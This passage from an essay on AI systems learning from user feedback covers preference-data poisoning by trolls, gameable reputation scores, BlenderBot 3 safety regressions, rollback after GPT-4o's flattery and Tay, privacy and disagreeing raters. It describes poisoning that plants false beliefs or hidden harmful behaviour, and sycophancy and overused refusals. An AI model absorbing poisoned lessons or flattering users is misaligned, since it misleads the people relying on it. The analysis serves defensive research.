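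Ordinary feedback diluted the attack less than one might expect. In an experiment on false financial news, also with two options, 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% with no hostile ratings. The researchers suggest that hostile ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings are mostly about other things and don't counteract them. This is a particular problem for common sense because very few honest users will ever rate a reply about a cockroach in a wine glass, so a handful of trolls could be the only people teaching the model about it.

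The paper's claim that the weakness doesn't depend on the training method is less convincing. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from single ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs, the reported effect was 11% on questions with two options and 5% in free text. The researchers call this comparable, but both figures are far below 65%. They also tested only small open models and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't examine.

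Other studies disagree about how much poisoned data an attacker needs. *SAFER* (2025) cites one experiment in which hostile examples making up 0.5% of the preference data gave a model a hidden harmful behaviour, and another in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds preferences may need many of them, and an attack that needs only a small, carefully chosen set of flipped labels. These results concern different attackers, and many such studies let the attacker write the replies or alter other people's labels, which a member of the public can't normally do.

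Developers can avoid poisoned ratings by training without ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a program calculates the rewards, for example by checking an answer to a mathematics problem, there are no outside preferences for an attacker to corrupt. But no program can calculate how dark the woman likes her crust, so developers who rely on this protection give up most of what she could teach.

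### Trusting some teachers more than others

A system can weight each user's feedback instead of discarding suspicious users. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) increases a user's weight when their earlier feedback turns out to match the actual outcome. The paper proves that the total loss from relying on the wrong users grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. If the system runs for 100 times as many rounds, the limit on the average loss per round falls to a tenth.

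A system can catch a bad teacher when it can check what they say against an outcome. If a user says that a hot tin won't mark a wooden table, sooner or later one will, and the system can learn that the user was wrong. There is no comparable outcome to show whether a joke was rude. Even when there is an outcome to check, the system has to wait for it.

A patient troll can also earn trust first. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies AI agents that report each other's misbehaviour, with each agent's reputation calculated from its record:

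reputation = (2 + true reports) / (3 + true reports + false reports)

A newcomer starts with a reputation of 2/3. An agent that files two false reports for every true one has a reputation of about 0.36 after 30 reports. Its reputation never falls below 1/3, so it can keep lying indefinitely and still have some influence. The paper proposes that a false report should lower reputation more than a true one raises it. Applied to people, the same rule would slow learning from honest teachers who sometimes make mistakes.

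### When the model changes after its safety test

A safety evaluation describes a model as it was when tested. If the model then learns from its users, the results apply only to the extent that the learning hasn't changed what the tests measured, and the only way to find out is to test again.

BlenderBot 3 shows how learning from the public can go wrong even when nobody attacks the training. Xu and colleagues measured how often the small model gave safe replies in increasingly hostile conversations, before and after it learned from replies labelled good or bad. They then added training examples that taught it to politely decline unsafe topics but not safe ones.

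| Conversation | Before | After learning from labelled replies | With the added safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 98.2% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Slightly hostile | 90.0% | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| More hostile | 79.6% | 79.6% | 99.6% |
| Most hostile | 64.2% | 59.8% | 99.6% |

Learning from the labelled replies improved the model's replies overall and barely changed its safety in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, which had the worst conversations, the model became 4.4 points less safe. The drop is modest and has no reported margin of error, but a developer who re-tested only with polite users would have missed it.

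Repairs need testing too. An earlier attempt taught the model a single stock phrase for declining, which made 99.4% of its replies safe in the most hostile conversations. But the share of replies that the reward model rated good fell to 39.7%, probably because the model also used the phrase when nothing was wrong.

The team also retrained the separate program that blocks unsafe replies. On data from the public website, its score for recognising unsafe messages rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. On an older test with deliberately difficult messages, it fell from 86 to 79. Xu and colleagues describe performance on the older tests as similar, but that is true only of the others. Developers who retrain a system on new failures should therefore repeat the old tests as well as running new ones.

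All this favours learning in batches. A company can freeze each new version, test it and release it only if it passes, which it couldn't do for a model that changes after every reply. The drawback is delay. If the company trains a new version each month and tests it for a week, a user's correction takes between one and about five weeks to reach anyone, including her, and by then she probably no longer needs it.

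### Undoing a lesson, or keeping it to one person

If a bad lesson gets through the tests, the company can go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o flatter users. Rolling back also removes the good lessons learned since that version, unless the company retrains without the suspect data. It can't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed.

Rollback depends on somebody noticing the problem. Tay's posts were obvious, but a slightly greater tendency to write insecure programs could go unnoticed for months. The withdrawn system also has to stay offline. A week after withdrawing Tay, Microsoft accidentally put it back on Twitter during testing, and it began posting about drugs.

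Applying each user's lessons only to that user is the fastest of these protections, because a correction can take effect at once. It also means that a troll mostly spoils his own assistant. BlenderBot 3 did some of this by storing short notes about what a person had said, such as owning a black cat, and Shuster and colleagues let people look at the notes their conversation had produced. But when the woman discovered that her new tin warps in a hot oven, everyone else who owns the tin would still have to teach the same lesson.

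Private lessons don't remove the need for testing either. The experiments on flattery showed that a profile of the user can make an assistant more sycophantic without any change to its weights, so testers would need to try a system with many kinds of stored notes. Private lessons can also harm other people. If a robot learns from its owner that hot tins are safe to touch, it may hand one to a guest.

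The developer should probably combine these methods according to how many people a lesson could affect. A note about one person's crust can take effect immediately, but a claim about all tins should wait until the developer has checked it against other evidence and tested the new version of the system.

### Privacy and consent

An assistant learns the most about people from the conversations they have most reason to keep private. A complaint such as "my husband can't chew crust that hard since his operation" explains what was wrong with the advice, but it also reveals the health problem of a man who never agreed to talk to the assistant.

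Meta restricted BlenderBot 3 to adults who had accepted its terms. Shuster and colleagues report that users who didn't want Meta to record a conversation could untick a box labelled "Share your anonymized conversation to help AI research". Users also agreed not to include personal information, and the researchers took steps to remove identifying details. Meta eventually released over 353,000 conversations.

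These protections are stronger than a line in a long contract, but they have limits. If a box is ticked by default, the system collects data from people who never noticed it. Removing names doesn't necessarily hide someone whose job, illness and home town all appear in the same conversation. Once other researchers have copied a public collection, a user who changes her mind can't withdraw her words.

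Training adds another risk, because a model may reproduce some of the text it learned from. Hillel and colleagues list the retrieval of training data among the known weaknesses of language models. A note about the husband's operation is easy to delete, but if a model shared by many users was trained on the conversation, deleting the conversation doesn't remove what the model learned, and a stranger might be able to draw it out.

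Asking for consent more carefully would slow learning, since fewer people would agree, and it would change who does the teaching. Even among BlenderBot 3's users, only 31% ever gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the ratings of what counted as a good reply came only from that minority.

### When honest teachers disagree

Filters for trolls work on the assumption that there is a right answer and that most people give it. That is reasonable for a question like whether hot metal burns, but less so for manners. In some homes a guest who takes the last slice of cake is greedy, and in others a guest who refuses it insults the cook. People from both kinds of home could correct an assistant in good faith and teach it opposite things.

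Xu and colleagues measured how often teachers disagree about the same reply. They showed crowdworkers BlenderBot 3's replies along with the conversations, and took the majority verdict of three people on each reply.

| User's verdict on the reply | Crowdworkers judged it good |
|---|---|
| Liked it | 89.7% |
| Gave no rating | 82.5% |
| Nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Off topic | 38.4% |

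Crowdworkers approved of more than half of the replies that users called nonsensical and nearly half of those they called inappropriate. Trolls don't explain this, because the figures were almost the same in ordinary conversations (54.4% and 44.0%). Some users may have pressed the wrong button or been in a bad mood. Others may have known what they meant, while the crowdworkers had to guess. The data come from American adults and don't record their backgrounds, so they show that individuals disagree but not how communities disagree.

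Methods for catching trolls can easily misclassify this kind of disagreement as malice. Ju and colleagues' filter discards people whose labels often differ from the predictions of a model trained on everyone else's labels. If one user in twenty comes from a home where guests should refuse the last slice, the filter may remove the people who could have taught the assistant that custom.

A method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) could do more harm. It learns a trust value for each teacher, which becomes negative if she consistently disagrees with what the model currently rewards. The software then reverses her choices and learns from the result. This is a clever way to learn from a saboteur who always lies. But if an honest woman kept saying that guests should refuse the slice, the software would count her answers as further evidence that they should take it.

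*Hail to the Thief* (2025) makes a related point about a different kind of training, in which several computers share their models' answers. It warns against discarding answers with unusual rewards, because they aren't necessarily malicious, and a model that is still learning needs the few unusually good ones to improve.

Evidence can settle disputes about hot tins, and the woman remains the authority on her own crust, but neither rule determines whose corrections about customs should count. A shared model could learn that customs differ and ask the host which to follow. But sometimes it has to act before it can ask anyone, and some customs are unfair to somebody at the table. In those cases the developer has to choose whose judgement to follow, even after collecting more feedback.
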